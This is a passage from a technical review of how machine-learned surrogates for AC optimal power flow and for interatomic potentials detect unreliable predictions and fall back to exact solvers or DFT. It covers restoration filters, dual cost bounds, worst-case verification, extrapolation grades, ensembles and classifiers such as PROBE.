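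Operators want fast approximations because they have to solve the problem again whenever demand changes. Simulating one day hour by hour in 10,000 scenarios requires 240,000 solutions. In *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026), the standard solver used as a reference took 0.22 seconds per case on a grid of only 14 buses. At that speed, 240,000 cases would take more than 14 hours. Liu and colleagues note that because solvers are slow, operators often have to use a linear approximation, DC optimal power flow, which ignores differences in voltage and can produce dispatches that violate the real limits.

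### The predicted state and the solved state

The power-flow equations link the voltages at all buses to the power that enters and leaves the grid at each one. Given the demand and the generators' settings, a program can solve these equations for the remaining voltages and the load on each line. This takes much less computation than optimal power flow because the program doesn't have to search for the best settings.

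A surrogate can predict only the settings and leave the rest to a power-flow solver, or it can predict the voltage at every bus and calculate everything else with simple formulas. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Even with the power-flow solve included in their time, the networks that predicted only settings were 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimisation, and the speedup grew with grid size. The networks that predicted all voltages were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

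The faster design checks limits on a state that the grid may never enter. On the 793-bus grid, the ordinarily trained version's average mismatch in active power at individual loads was about 10 percent, but its total power matched total demand to within 1 percent because surpluses at some buses cancelled shortfalls at others. Solving the power-flow equations reduces these mismatches to within the solver's tolerance, so checking the solved state shows what the predicted settings would do, as far as the grid model is accurate.

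Checking the predicted state can also raise false alarms. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit (a multiple of the grid's reference value) on a line with very low impedance produces a current error of about 50 per unit. A nearly correct prediction can therefore appear to overload a line severely, just as a fine ripple in a predicted solution can leave a large residual in a heat equation.

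Accurate voltage predictions do not guarantee feasible outputs either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks that replace the power-flow solver itself and applied two feasibility standards to their outputs. Generally, fewer than 20 percent of the outputs met the practical standard, even though the voltages were relatively accurate. The share was lowest when both the loads and the grid layout had changed.

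### A residual for power flow

With the conventional form of the power-flow equations, checking whether the equations balance misses some errors. A generator bus has a fixed voltage, and the program calculates its reactive power from the equations after a neural network predicts the other voltages. The reactive-power equation at that bus therefore always balances, even when the calculated value is wrong.

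*Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers* (Stiasny and Cremer, 2026) measured this effect on a 9-bus grid. A third of the residuals for the reactive part of the current were zero by construction, but the errors had moved to neighbouring buses, and the other residuals were larger than in the paper's own formulation.

The formulation treats each generator as a current source whose reactive current depends on the gap between its actual voltage and its target, so no equation is satisfied automatically. The residual contains the current imbalance at every bus and the voltage mismatch around every loop of lines. The score for each case is half the sum of the squared residuals, which took about 30 microseconds to compute with unoptimised code.

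Stiasny and Cremer trained a network on 2,000 cases and used it to find how much a generator's output had to change to balance the grid. Most errors were below 0.001 per unit. The cases with larger errors also had larger residuals and stood out clearly in a plot. The paper gives no correlation or AUROC, and the test does not cover a larger grid or a deliberate shift in conditions.

Even a good prediction can have a high score. Some combinations of settings and demand have no exact solution, for example because the generators produce too little to cover losses in the lines, so even the best possible voltages leave a residual, much like the residual floor of the airfoil flows. Stiasny and Cremer therefore included such cases in the training data, which made the error in the predicted residual more than ten times smaller on unbalanced settings, with almost no change on balanced ones. An alarm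 based on this score would still need to distinguish a wrong prediction from impossible settings.

### Repairing a dispatch with repeated power-flow solves

Afrin and Ardakanian use the solved state both to detect a bad dispatch and to repair it. Their restoration filter works with any surrogate that returns generator settings, and needs no training:

1. It moves any setting outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.
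2. It solves the power-flow equations for these settings. If the solver finds no solution, the filter declares failure.
3. It checks every generator, voltage and line against its limits, with small tolerances such as 0.001 per unit for voltage. If all pass, it returns the settings.
4. Otherwise it computes a violation score, the square root of the sum of the squared excesses over the limits.
5. It calculates how the score would change with each setting, adjusts the settings to lower it, and returns to step 1.

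The filter allows 40 power-flow solves per case and declares failure if none of them gives an acceptable dispatch.

Step 5 needs the gradient of the score, but the solved voltages have no explicit formula in terms of the settings. They are defined only by the requirement that the power-flow equations, *F*(voltages, settings) = 0, hold. When a setting changes, the voltages must change so that *F* stays at zero, which gives

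change in voltages = −*J*⁻¹ × (change in *F* caused directly by the settings)

where *J* is the derivative of *F* with respect to the voltages. The program therefore gets the gradient from one extra linear solve, without another power-flow solve.

The filter sizes the adjustment to bring the predicted score to zero, its best possible value. Suppose one bus is 0.02 per unit above its voltage limit. Raising one generator's voltage setting by 1 unit would raise the score by 0.8, and raising a second generator's by the same amount would raise it by 0.4. The filter lowers the two settings by 0.02 and 0.01, in proportion to their effect on the score. The predicted drop in the score is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.02, which equals the violation. Because the true relation between settings and score is curved, the actual score may not reach zero. If it doesn't, the filter repeats the cycle from the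 new settings.

### Results under four shifts

Afrin and Ardakanian tested the filter on a 14-bus grid with three existing surrogates. DeepOPF predicts some of the settings and reconstructs the rest. The physics-informed network has the grid's equations in its training objective. FSNet runs an iterative search for an allowed dispatch each time it makes a prediction. All three had been trained only on demand within 10 percent of normal.

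The four shifts come from STORM-OPF, an earlier benchmark by the same researchers. STORM-OPF found that accurate surrogates can fail badly under stress, and that adding stressed cases to the training data does not consistently fix this. Each row of the table covers 1,000 cases and gives the share of predictions that met every limit before correction.

| Conditions | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
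|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load moved to other places | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Mean | 46.0% | 21.4% | 98.8% |

With the filter, all three surrogates reached 100 percent under all conditions. The means include the familiar cases; over the four shifts alone, the uncorrected shares were 32.5, 1.9 and 98.5 percent.

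The next table compares the average time per case. The third row estimates this time if every failed prediction went straight to the full solver, assuming the timings cover the same mix of cases.

| Method | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and check only | 33 ms | 29 ms | 64 ms |
| With the filter | 70 ms | 68 ms | 64 ms |
| Failed cases sent to the solver (estimate) | 151 ms | 202 ms | 66 ms |
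| Solver for every case | 220 ms | 220 ms | 220 ms |

Compared with direct fallback, the filter roughly halves the time for DeepOPF and cuts it to a third for the physics-informed network. The choice makes little difference for FSNet, which rarely fails. The filter is about three times faster than the solver in every column. This gain is small, but the solver has little to compute on 14 buses, and the figures of Giraud and colleagues suggest a larger gain on bigger grids.

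Correcting a failed prediction took about 50 to 70 milliseconds on average. A prediction and its check took about 30 milliseconds, so most repairs probably needed only a few extra solves. If each solve also takes about 30 milliseconds, a case that used all 40 allowed solves would take more than a second, over five times as long as the full solver. The filter would lose its speed advantage after about seven solves, so a lower limit would make more sense if a solver were available as a fallback.

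The filter repaired every case, so that situation did not arise. Afrin and Ardakanian leave open what to do when the filter fails, but recommend combining it with a reliable fallback. It is not guaranteed to find an allowed dispatch within its budget, even if one exists. They tested it on only one small grid and four constructed shifts.

Liu and colleagues tested full fallback on grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses. One of their methods solves the power-flow equations for the predicted settings and attempts to call the optimiser if the result breaks a limit. Across the benchmark, such corrections were the main reason dispatches stayed within the limits under heavy load, but they took extra computing time. Under heavy load on the 118-bus grid, the prediction error of their top-ranked AC surrogate, a plain neural network, rose from 0.3 to 87 percent. The AC figures leave out cases in which the power-flow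 solver found no solution, so they may understate the failures.

### How far an allowed dispatch is from the cheapest

The filter ignores cost while it searches. To measure the effect, Afrin and Ardakanian ran the full solver from five starting points per case and kept the cheapest allowed result. The corrected dispatches cost on average 4 percent more than this reference for DeepOPF, 1 percent more for the physics-informed network and 10 percent more for FSNet, which needed the filter least.

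The solver, run from a single starting point, found a dispatch 13 percent more expensive than the reference. AC optimal power flow can have several local optima, which are dispatches that no small change makes cheaper, though a quite different dispatch may cost less. Handing a case to the solver therefore does not guarantee the cheapest dispatch, and a user who wants to know how much money a dispatch wastes needs a different check.

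A lower bound on the cost provides one. In the example of the town, let *a* and *b* be the outputs of the two generators, and guess that power in the town is worth $48 per MWh. Since B costs more than that, any allowed dispatch satisfies

20*a* + 50*b* ≥ 20*a* + 48*b* = 48(*a* + *b*) − 28*a* ≥ 48 × 100 − 28 × 60 = 3,120

Every allowed dispatch costs at least $3,120. The dispatch of 50 and 50 costs $3,500, so it is at most about 12 percent above the optimum, and the actual gap is 9 percent.

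Other guesses also give valid bounds. Guessing $50 gives $3,200, which is the optimal cost, while guessing $30 gives $2,400. The dual problem is to find the prices that give the highest lower bound. A neural network can therefore predict the prices, and a bad prediction makes the bound looser but still valid. *PGLearn* (2025) explains that valid dual solutions are easy to construct whenever every variable has finite upper and lower limits, as in the power-flow problems it covers.

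*Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) presents a general method in which a network predicts some dual variables and the rest are computed with a formula. The method ran 1,000 times faster than commercial solvers, and its bounds were within 0.5 percent of the optimum on average.

### The gap between cost and bound as a fallback trigger

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, used the bound to decide when to call the solver. One network predicts a dispatch and another predicts the prices. If the dispatch's cost exceeds the bound by more than a percentage chosen by the user, the program calls the solver. Every dispatch that the program accepts is therefore certain to be within that percentage of the lowest possible cost.

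This guarantee holds for each case separately. Unlike conformal calibration, it doesn't assume that new cases resemble held-out ones, and it doesn't require an unknown stability constant. An unfamiliar input can make the networks' predictions worse, but the gap then widens and the case goes to the solver.

The team tested the rule on 240,000 cases for each of three grids based on the European transmission system. The table gives the speed-up over the solver alone, with networks trained for a tolerance of 1 percent.

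| Buses | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speed-up, 0.5% tolerance | Speed-up, 1% | Speed-up, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 91 s | 0.03 s | 2 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 200 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by the deferral rate, so a speed-up of 388 means the solver received less than about 0.3 percent of the cases, if these took a typical time to solve. Speed-ups were low at the 0.5 percent tolerance because the training objective stopped rewarding improvements once the gap was below 1 percent. Networks trained without this cut-off were 82 to 168 times faster than the solver at the 0.5 percent tolerance.

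The solver times assume 24 processor cores working perfectly in parallel, while the networks ran on a graphics card. The speed-ups also exclude training, which took 28 to 70 minutes. With training included, the networks would save time only after 6 to 19 batches of this size.

These tests use economic dispatch, a linear problem without voltages or reactive power. Line limits are soft, so a dispatch may overload a line at a very high penalty. Because the penalty is part of the cost, a serious overload widens the gap and triggers fallback, but a certified dispatch may still slightly overload a line.

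To find a lower bound on the cost of AC optimal power flow, mathematicians first relax the problem by replacing an equation that links the voltages at the two ends of a line with an inequality. The relaxed problem allows more solutions, so its minimum cost can't be higher than the original's, and any lower bound on it also holds for the original. Rafiei and Chevalier (2026), in *Activate the Dual Cones*, simplified the dual of such a relaxation and derived a function that gives a guaranteed lower bound on cost. On grids of 3 to 1,354 buses, the simplified form gave the same bounds as an established solver. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes networks that predict dual solutions for a relaxation of this type.

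The relaxed optimum can cost less than any real dispatch, and training the model does not remove this gap. If the gap is 3 percent on some grid, a tolerance of 2 percent would send every case to the solver, even when the prediction is perfect. The certificate also requires a dispatch that meets the real limits, which the restoration filter could supply.

### Verifying the worst case before deployment

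The checks so far run once per case. Verification is done before a trained network is used, and it bounds the largest violation the network could produce for any demand in a stated range.

The simplest method passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. If two internal values both lie between 0 and 1, it bounds their difference between −1 and 1. This bound is guaranteed but may be far too loose, since the two values might always be equal. Giraud and colleagues use a tool that tracks some of these relations and splits the range into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. The tool determines only whether a violation can exceed a given size, so the program runs it with different sizes until it has narrowed down the largest possible violation or run out of time.

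They also trained networks with a penalty on a quick version of this bound. For the networks that predict only settings, the table shows the most by which a generator exceeds its active-power limits, in per unit.

| Buses | Worst of 5,000 test cases | Verified bound, ordinary training | Verified bound, training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
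| 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

The test cases showed no violations on any grid. The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound, and the time limit of 100 or 300 seconds left some bounds loose. For a network that predicts all voltages on the 793-bus grid, the bound was 3,820 after ordinary training and 4.66 after training with the penalty. The larger bound is mostly due to the looseness of the method.

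A program can also easily prevent excess generator output by capping the settings, as the restoration filter does in its first step. It cannot directly cap line loads or voltages elsewhere on the grid, because these follow from the physics. The penalty reduced the verified bound on line overloads to zero on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, it reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 per unit, which Giraud and colleagues acknowledge may still be too large for widespread use.

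The tool could verify line loads and voltages away from the generators only for the networks that predict every voltage. For the others, an iterative power-flow solver computes these quantities, and the tool cannot trace bounds through its iterations. The operator therefore has to choose between a design that can be verified in advance and one whose dispatches always balance the grid.

The bounds apply only to loads between 60 and 100 percent of their nominal values. They shrink over narrower ranges, almost to zero for the networks that predict settings, so an operator could use a network only in the range where its bound is acceptable and send other cases to the solver.

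Klamkin and colleagues propose a rule that calls the solver for the rare bad cases and uses the network for the rest. They argue against using verification to decide whether to adopt a surrogate at all. Surrogates with an average excess cost below 1 percent can have worst cases above 100 percent, so a worst-case test would reject networks that are almost always good.

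## Interatomic potentials: uncertainty that calls for a quantum calculation

A program can check a predicted dispatch against the power-flow equations within milliseconds. No comparable check exists for predicted forces between atoms, so researchers in this field have long relied on uncertainty estimates.

An interatomic potential takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns the group's energy and the force on each atom. A molecular dynamics program uses the forces to move every atom over a time step, usually about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), then computes the forces again. Millions of these steps can show how a metal melts or how fast ions move through a battery material.

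Accurate forces come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation that works out how electrons are arranged around the atoms. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Materials*, ran DFT on 20 materials with 4 to 12 atoms each. Each calculation took between 22 seconds and 106 minutes on eight processor cores. Even at 22 seconds per step, a million-step simulation would take more than eight months.

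A machine-learned interatomic potential learns from stored DFT results and replaces the quantum calculation. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, describe a common design, in which a network computes one energy term per atom from the arrangement of its neighbours:

total energy = sum of the atoms' energy terms

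force on an atom = −(slope of the total energy as that atom moves)

### Why there is no cheap residual

The equations of DFT describe electrons, but a potential returns only energy and forces, so its prediction cannot be checked by substituting it into the equations. Computing the electrons for the check would require the whole DFT calculation. Climate schemes have the same problem.

General laws of physics are cheaper to test, but many potentials satisfy them by construction. Take the conservation of energy for one moving atom. The rate of change of its total energy, motion plus potential energy, is

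velocity × force + velocity × slope of the potential energy

Because the force is the negative slope of the potential energy, changes in kinetic and potential energy cancel for any potential. If a potential makes a chemical bond twice as stiff as it really is, the simulated bond still conserves energy but vibrates 41 percent too fast.

Symmetry checks are no better as a test, because many potentials pass them even when their predictions are wrong. These potentials depend only on the atoms' relative positions, so rotating a molecule rotates its forces, and the forces always add up to zero. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested six models on octanedioic acid, a molecule outside their training data, and found that the directions of the forces were almost exactly right even where their sizes were substantially wrong.

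Some newer potentials predict the forces with a separate output, which saves computation but breaks exact energy conservation. The gap between these forces and those calculated from the slope of the energy can serve as a warning signal. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap behaved much like the disagreement within an ensemble. The gap can miss an error that both outputs share.

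### Pausing a simulation to run the quantum calculation

In 2012 Artrith and Behler used the disagreement between neural networks to choose which atomic arrangements needed another quantum calculation, according to a review by Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*. Later programs built the choice into the simulation, a method known as on-the-fly learning:

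1. The potential predicts the energy, the forces and their uncertainty for the current positions.
2. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the atoms move according to the predicted forces.
3. If it is above the threshold, the simulation pauses and the program runs DFT on these positions.
4. The program adds the DFT result to the training data, refits the potential and continues.

Implementations differ in the details. In *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation* (2019), the program moves the atoms with the DFT forces if it classifies the potential as unreliable, and usually collects several new structures before refitting. After each refit, *On-the-fly machine learned force fields for the study of warm dense matter* (2024) resets the threshold to the largest estimated force error in the next step.

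The deferral rate is high at first and falls as the training data grow. Chepkasov and colleagues cite work in which this method skipped more than 99 percent of the quantum calculations during training. They also describe a simulation of silver iodide, a solid whose silver ions begin to move quickly through it at about 420 K. A 15-picosecond training run needed 39 DFT calculations. The finished potential then simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of several temperatures, and the silver ions sped up sharply between 400 and 450 K.

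An early test on lithium compared an uncertainty threshold with a fixed schedule of solver calls, a comparison that is missing for the ANCHOR alarm. Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 atoms at the melting temperature. Adding a DFT calculation every 100 steps took 1,500 extra calculations, and the simulation still broke down, typically after 150 picoseconds instead of 15. With the uncertainty threshold, the simulation ran for half a microsecond without breaking down and needed only about 50 extra calculations, so the timing of the calls mattered far more than their number.

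The alarm can only flag arrangements that the simulation reaches. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study by Kang and others of potentials for 112 solids, all with very small test errors. The potentials got rare events wrong in about 9 percent of the materials. In copper iodide, the potential missed a defect that should form spontaneously, so an ordinary simulation would not be expected to reach the defect and set off the alarm. One remedy adds an artificial force that pushes the atoms towards arrangements with high uncertainty. In a simulation of a proton moving within a molecule, this produced 90 transfers in half a nanosecond, compared with none in an ordinary simulation at the same temperature.

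Training data selected for triggering an alarm are also unrepresentative, because they consist of unusual arrangements of atoms. Chepkasov and colleagues report that random selection produced a better potential than alarm-based selection in at least one comparison.

### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev used the extrapolation grade as their warning signal. It is easiest to explain for a potential that is a weighted sum of features. The features are numbers that describe how an atom's neighbours are arranged, and training sets the weights.

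Suppose there are two features. The program picks two training examples, the active set, whose feature lists point in directions as different as possible. Let these be (2, 1) and (1, 3). The grade of a new arrangement depends on how much of each example is needed to build it:

new features = *g*₁ × (2, 1) + *g*₂ × (1, 3)

grade = the larger of |*g*₁| and |*g*₂|

For a new arrangement with features (3.5, 3), *g*₁ is 1.5 and *g*₂ is 0.5, so the grade is 1.5. For (1.5, 2), both are 0.5 and the grade is 0.5. The grade is also a ratio of areas. The two training examples span a parallelogram with an area of 5, and replacing the first with (3.5, 3) increases the area to 7.5, 1.5 times as large. A grade above 1 means the new arrangement would enlarge the region the training data span.

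The grade matters because a weighted sum of predictions combines their errors with the same weights. If the potential is wrong by at most 0.1 on each training example, and the true energy is also a weighted sum of the features, the error for (3.5, 3) is at most 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. With a grade of 10, the same calculation gives an error bound of at least 1.

Unlike the density scores described earlier, the grade does not depend on units. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) points out that multiplying a feature by a constant leaves the grade unchanged, which makes it easier to reuse a threshold. A search for the best position of a molecule on a surface, in *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024), sent arrangements with a grade above 2.1 to DFT and stopped the calculation once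 the grade exceeded 10. In a threshold test that Chepkasov and colleagues describe, raising the limit from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed at about 0.015 eV/Å, but the largest error rose. (Forces between atoms are usually given in electronvolts per ångström, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

Programs can also compute a grade for each atom's neighbourhood. A simulation of a crack or a crystal defect may contain thousands of atoms, too many for DFT, but only a few unfamiliar neighbourhoods. *In operando active learning of interatomic interaction during large-scale simulations* (2020) cuts out such a neighbourhood and builds a repeating cell of 100 to 200 atoms around it for the quantum calculation. The result improves the potential, and the large simulation continues.

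The error limit above does not hold if the true energy is not a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the model is *y* = *ax* and the truth is *y* = *x*², with training data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best value of *a* is 0.75. At *x* = 0.5 the model predicts 0.375, but the true value is 0.25. The grade at this point is only 0.5, because the point is well inside the training range. More data would determine *a* more precisely but would not reduce the error.

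Perez (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, argues that the dominant error in many practical potentials now comes from misspecification, meaning that no choice of parameters fits all the data. Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty in the parameters but ignore misspecification. A method that accounts for it gave ranges that contained the errors in the predicted properties of tungsten, including properties outside the training data.

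### A fixed threshold in larger simulations

A program usually sets its threshold on small cells and then applies it to large ones. If one familiar atom in 10,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, a cell of 100 atoms triggers a false alarm about 1 percent of the time, and a cell of 10,000 atoms about 63 percent of the time.

Lortaraprasert and colleagues measured this effect in ensembles. For familiar materials, such as a perfect nickel-aluminium crystal, the highest uncertainty of any atom grew with the size of the cell. For a crystal with a missing atom, it stayed about the same as the cell grew, so a large perfect crystal could score as high as a small damaged one. Averaging the uncertainty over all atoms avoided this growth but diluted the defect's contribution, until a large damaged crystal scored about the same as a perfect one.

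The alarms in the large crystals were partly justified, because the atoms with the highest uncertainty did have unusual neighbourhoods and larger force errors. But running DFT on these crystals helped little. Adding perfect crystals of 500 atoms to the training data barely lowered the uncertainty, while adding smaller crystals with a missing atom lowered the uncertainty on such defects by about a hundred times as much. A trained correction for cell size did not work for every system.

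### Universal potentials and ensembles of different designs

The potentials described so far cover one material or a few. Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table and train on databases that can hold a hundred million or more DFT results. Training an ensemble of them takes a lot of computing, because a single training run can take thousands of hours on graphics processors.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, avoid this by combining eleven universal potentials that other groups had already trained. For each structure, the program averages the eleven force predictions and finds the largest deviation from this average that each potential shows on any atom. The signal is

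*U* = square root of the sum of (weight × largest deviation²)

More accurate potentials have larger weights. On a test set of more than a million inorganic structures, *U* had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true force error. The team used this set to choose the weights and the number of potentials, but the correlation remained high on other collections, at 0.92 for metals and alloys, 0.88 for compounds of metals with light elements such as oxygen, and 0.82 for a mixed group that included carbon and battery materials.

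Liu and colleagues recommend running DFT on any structure whose *U* exceeds 1 eV/Å. For most materials, this threshold kept the typical force error of the remaining structures at or below about 0.1 eV/Å. They tested the rule while building a faster potential for tungsten from 1,139 structures, some with atoms squeezed very close together. About 4 percent of the data needed DFT, and the universal potentials supplied the rest. This reduced the error in the training forces from more than 10 eV/Å without any DFT to about 0.1 eV/Å. The finished potential matched one trained entirely on DFT results.

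*U* depends on the largest deviation of any atom, so it should also grow with the size of the cell. The structures used to set the threshold averaged about 50 to 90 atoms, so a cell of 10,000 atoms should trigger more alarms.

Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, use a single universal potential to measure how similar a new atom is to the training atoms. They group the training atoms of each element into clusters and compute the new atom's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster. The grade is this distance divided by a limit for that cluster. Between 2 and 5 percent of training atoms have a grade above 1. Calculating the grade adds only a few percent to the computation.

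The choice of features mattered a lot. The potential's last hidden layer worked poorly because it compresses each neighbourhood to 17 numbers, so different arrangements can look the same. Another set of features ranked errors slightly better but failed when the team pulled the atoms of a crystal apart. As the neighbours moved out of range, these features shrank towards zero, which lay inside the cloud of training data. The team chose a version that recorded the size of the features separately and detected both stretching and compression.

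Its rank correlation with the force errors was 0.50 on familiar data and 0.62 on unfamiliar data. An ensemble of three potentials of the same design reached 0.72 and 0.85, but took three times as long to train and run.

### Ensembles far outside the training data

Ensembles can also fail when the atoms are far from anything in the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues trained potentials on 4,788 carbon structures, including graphene, graphite and diamond. They compared four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members that differed in their training data, their random starting weights, the units removed by dropout, or the point in training at which they were saved.

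The team then stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10 percent and compared the predicted energies with DFT. For diamond, most DFT values lay outside the predicted ranges in all four ensembles. The predicted energy of the stretched crystal levelled off when it should have risen. Under stronger compression, the uncertainty rose more slowly than the error, then stopped rising or fell while the error kept growing. SchNet, a different kind of network, behaved similarly.

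The networks limit their internal values to a fixed range, and the team suspected that extreme inputs push all the members to the same end of it. But the values were also at the ends of the range for familiar structures, where the predictions were good, so this only partly explains the fall. Randomly switching off more units widened the ranges, though at 80 percent the network could no longer learn.

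Comparing the atoms' neighbourhoods with the training data did reveal the problem. The stretched and compressed diamond hardly overlapped with the training structures when plotted along the two directions in which the training data vary most. A user could combine this check with an ensemble, since the ensemble's spread alone does not measure how far a case is from the data.

Liu and colleagues found no such general fall in uncertainty, even for tungsten atoms forced very close together. Their potentials differ in design and training data, so they are probably less likely to give the same wrong value. Carbon was an exception in their tests too, because *U* was less closely linked to the error than it was for other materials.

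### A classifier for reliable and unreliable energies

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, train a small second network, PROBE, to label each prediction reliable or unreliable. PROBE resembles the error network in the climate models, but takes in the potential's internal description of each atom instead of the original input. The cutoff between the labels is the median error in the training data, which was 1.64 kcal/mol for the AIMNet2 potential.

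The test covered 3.76 million molecules that neither network had trained on. PROBE's label was right for 71.6 percent of them. The spread of an ensemble of four AIMNet2 networks had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the true error. When the team labelled molecules with above-median spread as unreliable, the ensemble was right in 57.6 percent of cases. Calling every molecule reliable would be right in 60 percent of cases but would never trigger fallback.

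A fairer comparison is between the errors each signal would catch. PROBE's scores imply that it labels about 37 percent of molecules unreliable and catches 61 percent of the errors above the boundary. The ensemble has to flag half of the molecules to catch about 60 percent. Sending the molecules PROBE flags to DFT would cut the average error by 68 percent, from about 2.3 to 0.75 kcal/mol, while sending the same number chosen at random would cut it by 37 percent.

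PROBE adds less than 1 percent to the computation and gives a probability with each label. For the 24 percent of molecules where that probability was at least 0.9, the label was right 93 percent of the time. With another potential, MACE-OFF23, the same design labeled 80.5 percent of molecules correctly. The boundary for "reliable" was 0.36 kcal/mol in that case, so "reliable" means something different for each potential.

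PROBE assesses only energy predictions, but a simulation also needs forces. The team expects it to perform worse on chemistry absent from the training data, and leaves for future work a test of training on common elements and evaluating on heavier ones.

### Why a signal can show almost no link to failure

Basu and Chakraborty got a more negative result with a signal that uses a single universal potential, CHGNet. For each of 200 materials, they made five copies of the structure, shifted the atoms at random by about 0.01 Å and measured how much CHGNet's predictions varied. The correlation between this variation and failure was 0.039, which is indistinguishable from zero.

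This signal measures how sensitive the prediction is to tiny movements. If CHGNet has learned the wrong energies for a whole family of materials, its errors will be similar in all five copies. Lakshmanan and Chopra's surrogates had the same weakness, since small input changes gave a misleading signal for the gas. The result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles, although the paper presents it as a challenge to model uncertainty in general.

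The paper's definition of failure is also a problem. In much of the paper, a potential fails if it predicts a force above 50 eV/Å, often on an artificial structure with atoms placed at mathematically chosen positions. DFT calculations on 18 of these structures all gave a maximum force above 50 eV/Å, so a perfect potential would have failed on every one. CHGNet predicted less than 50 eV/Å on 13 of the 18 and would have passed on those, although its forces were typically about 12 times too small. The paper also describes a model that predicts failures from a material's composition with an AUROC of 0.94. The same limit defined failure here, so the result shows that composition can be used to predict when a potential will give large forces, but it gives little information about the size of the errors.

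The table compares results for signals that use several potentials, one potential, or the distance from the training data.

| Study | Signal | What it had to rank | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 11 potentials of different designs | Force errors of inorganic structures | 0.87 |
| Lysogorskiy and colleagues | 3 potentials of one design | Force errors of single atoms | 0.72 and 0.85 |
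| Lysogorskiy and colleagues | Distance from training data | Force errors of single atoms | 0.50 and 0.62 |
| Mehdi and colleagues | 4 potentials of one design | Energy errors of molecules | 0.23 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 1 potential, atoms shifted slightly | Failure or success on 200 materials | 0.13 |

Using different designs probably helps, because potentials of the same design share mistakes, but that cannot explain the gap between 0.23 and 0.85 for ensembles of a single design. One likely reason for the gap is the quantity being predicted, since errors in the atoms' energy terms can cancel out in a molecule's total energy. Another likely reason is that the force errors in the tests of Liu and colleagues ranged from tiny to enormous, which makes them easier to rank than the errors of fairly similar molecules.

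Basu and Chakraborty also simulated a search of 647 candidates for materials that turn heat into electricity. Two potentials together found 253 of the 488 stable ones. Sending 130 candidates to DFT raised this to 306 when the composition model chose them and to 296 when they were chosen at random. The extra DFT calculations therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the model's choice of candidates for the rest.

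### When the quantum calculation is wrong

All of these studies treat DFT as the truth, but DFT approximates how electrons influence one another with a functional, and the many available functionals can disagree. A potential that copies one functional perfectly has no error by the measures above, even if that functional gives the wrong density for a liquid. Falling back to DFT with the same functional would give the same wrong density.

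Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, estimate the error against experiment. They trained five potentials on DFT results from different functionals or variants of them, and combined their predictions:

prediction = sum of (weight × prediction of each potential), with weights that add up to 1

They then searched for a range of plausible weights that made the combined predictions agree with measurements and made the spread of those predictions match the remaining errors. The measurements included the energies needed to break up 222 molecules and several properties of 44 solids. Suppose two potentials predict 10 and 12 for some property, and the calibration gives each a weight of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The combined prediction is 11, with an uncertainty of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If both predict 11, the uncertainty is zero.

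The team calibrated the method only on molecules and solids, then tested it on 21 liquids. Larger uncertainties went with larger density errors over several orders of magnitude. The combined potential had a typical density error of 0.44 g/cm³, the same as the best single potential, while the other four had errors of 0.52 to 0.80 g/cm³. These averages leave out arsenic, because three of the single potentials could not simulate it.

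The calibration underestimated the smallest uncertainties in the cohesive energies of solids by about half. The team also removed outliers before calibrating, including some that arose because the potentials could not form solid noble gases.

Running the method directly takes about 25 times as much computation as a simulation with a single potential, because it needs five simulations with five potentials in each. A faster version uses one network, trained with a separate output for each functional, and runs one simulation. It then estimates the results of the other four from how the property varies with the difference in energy. For liquid gallium, this gave almost the same uncertainty as the full calculation.

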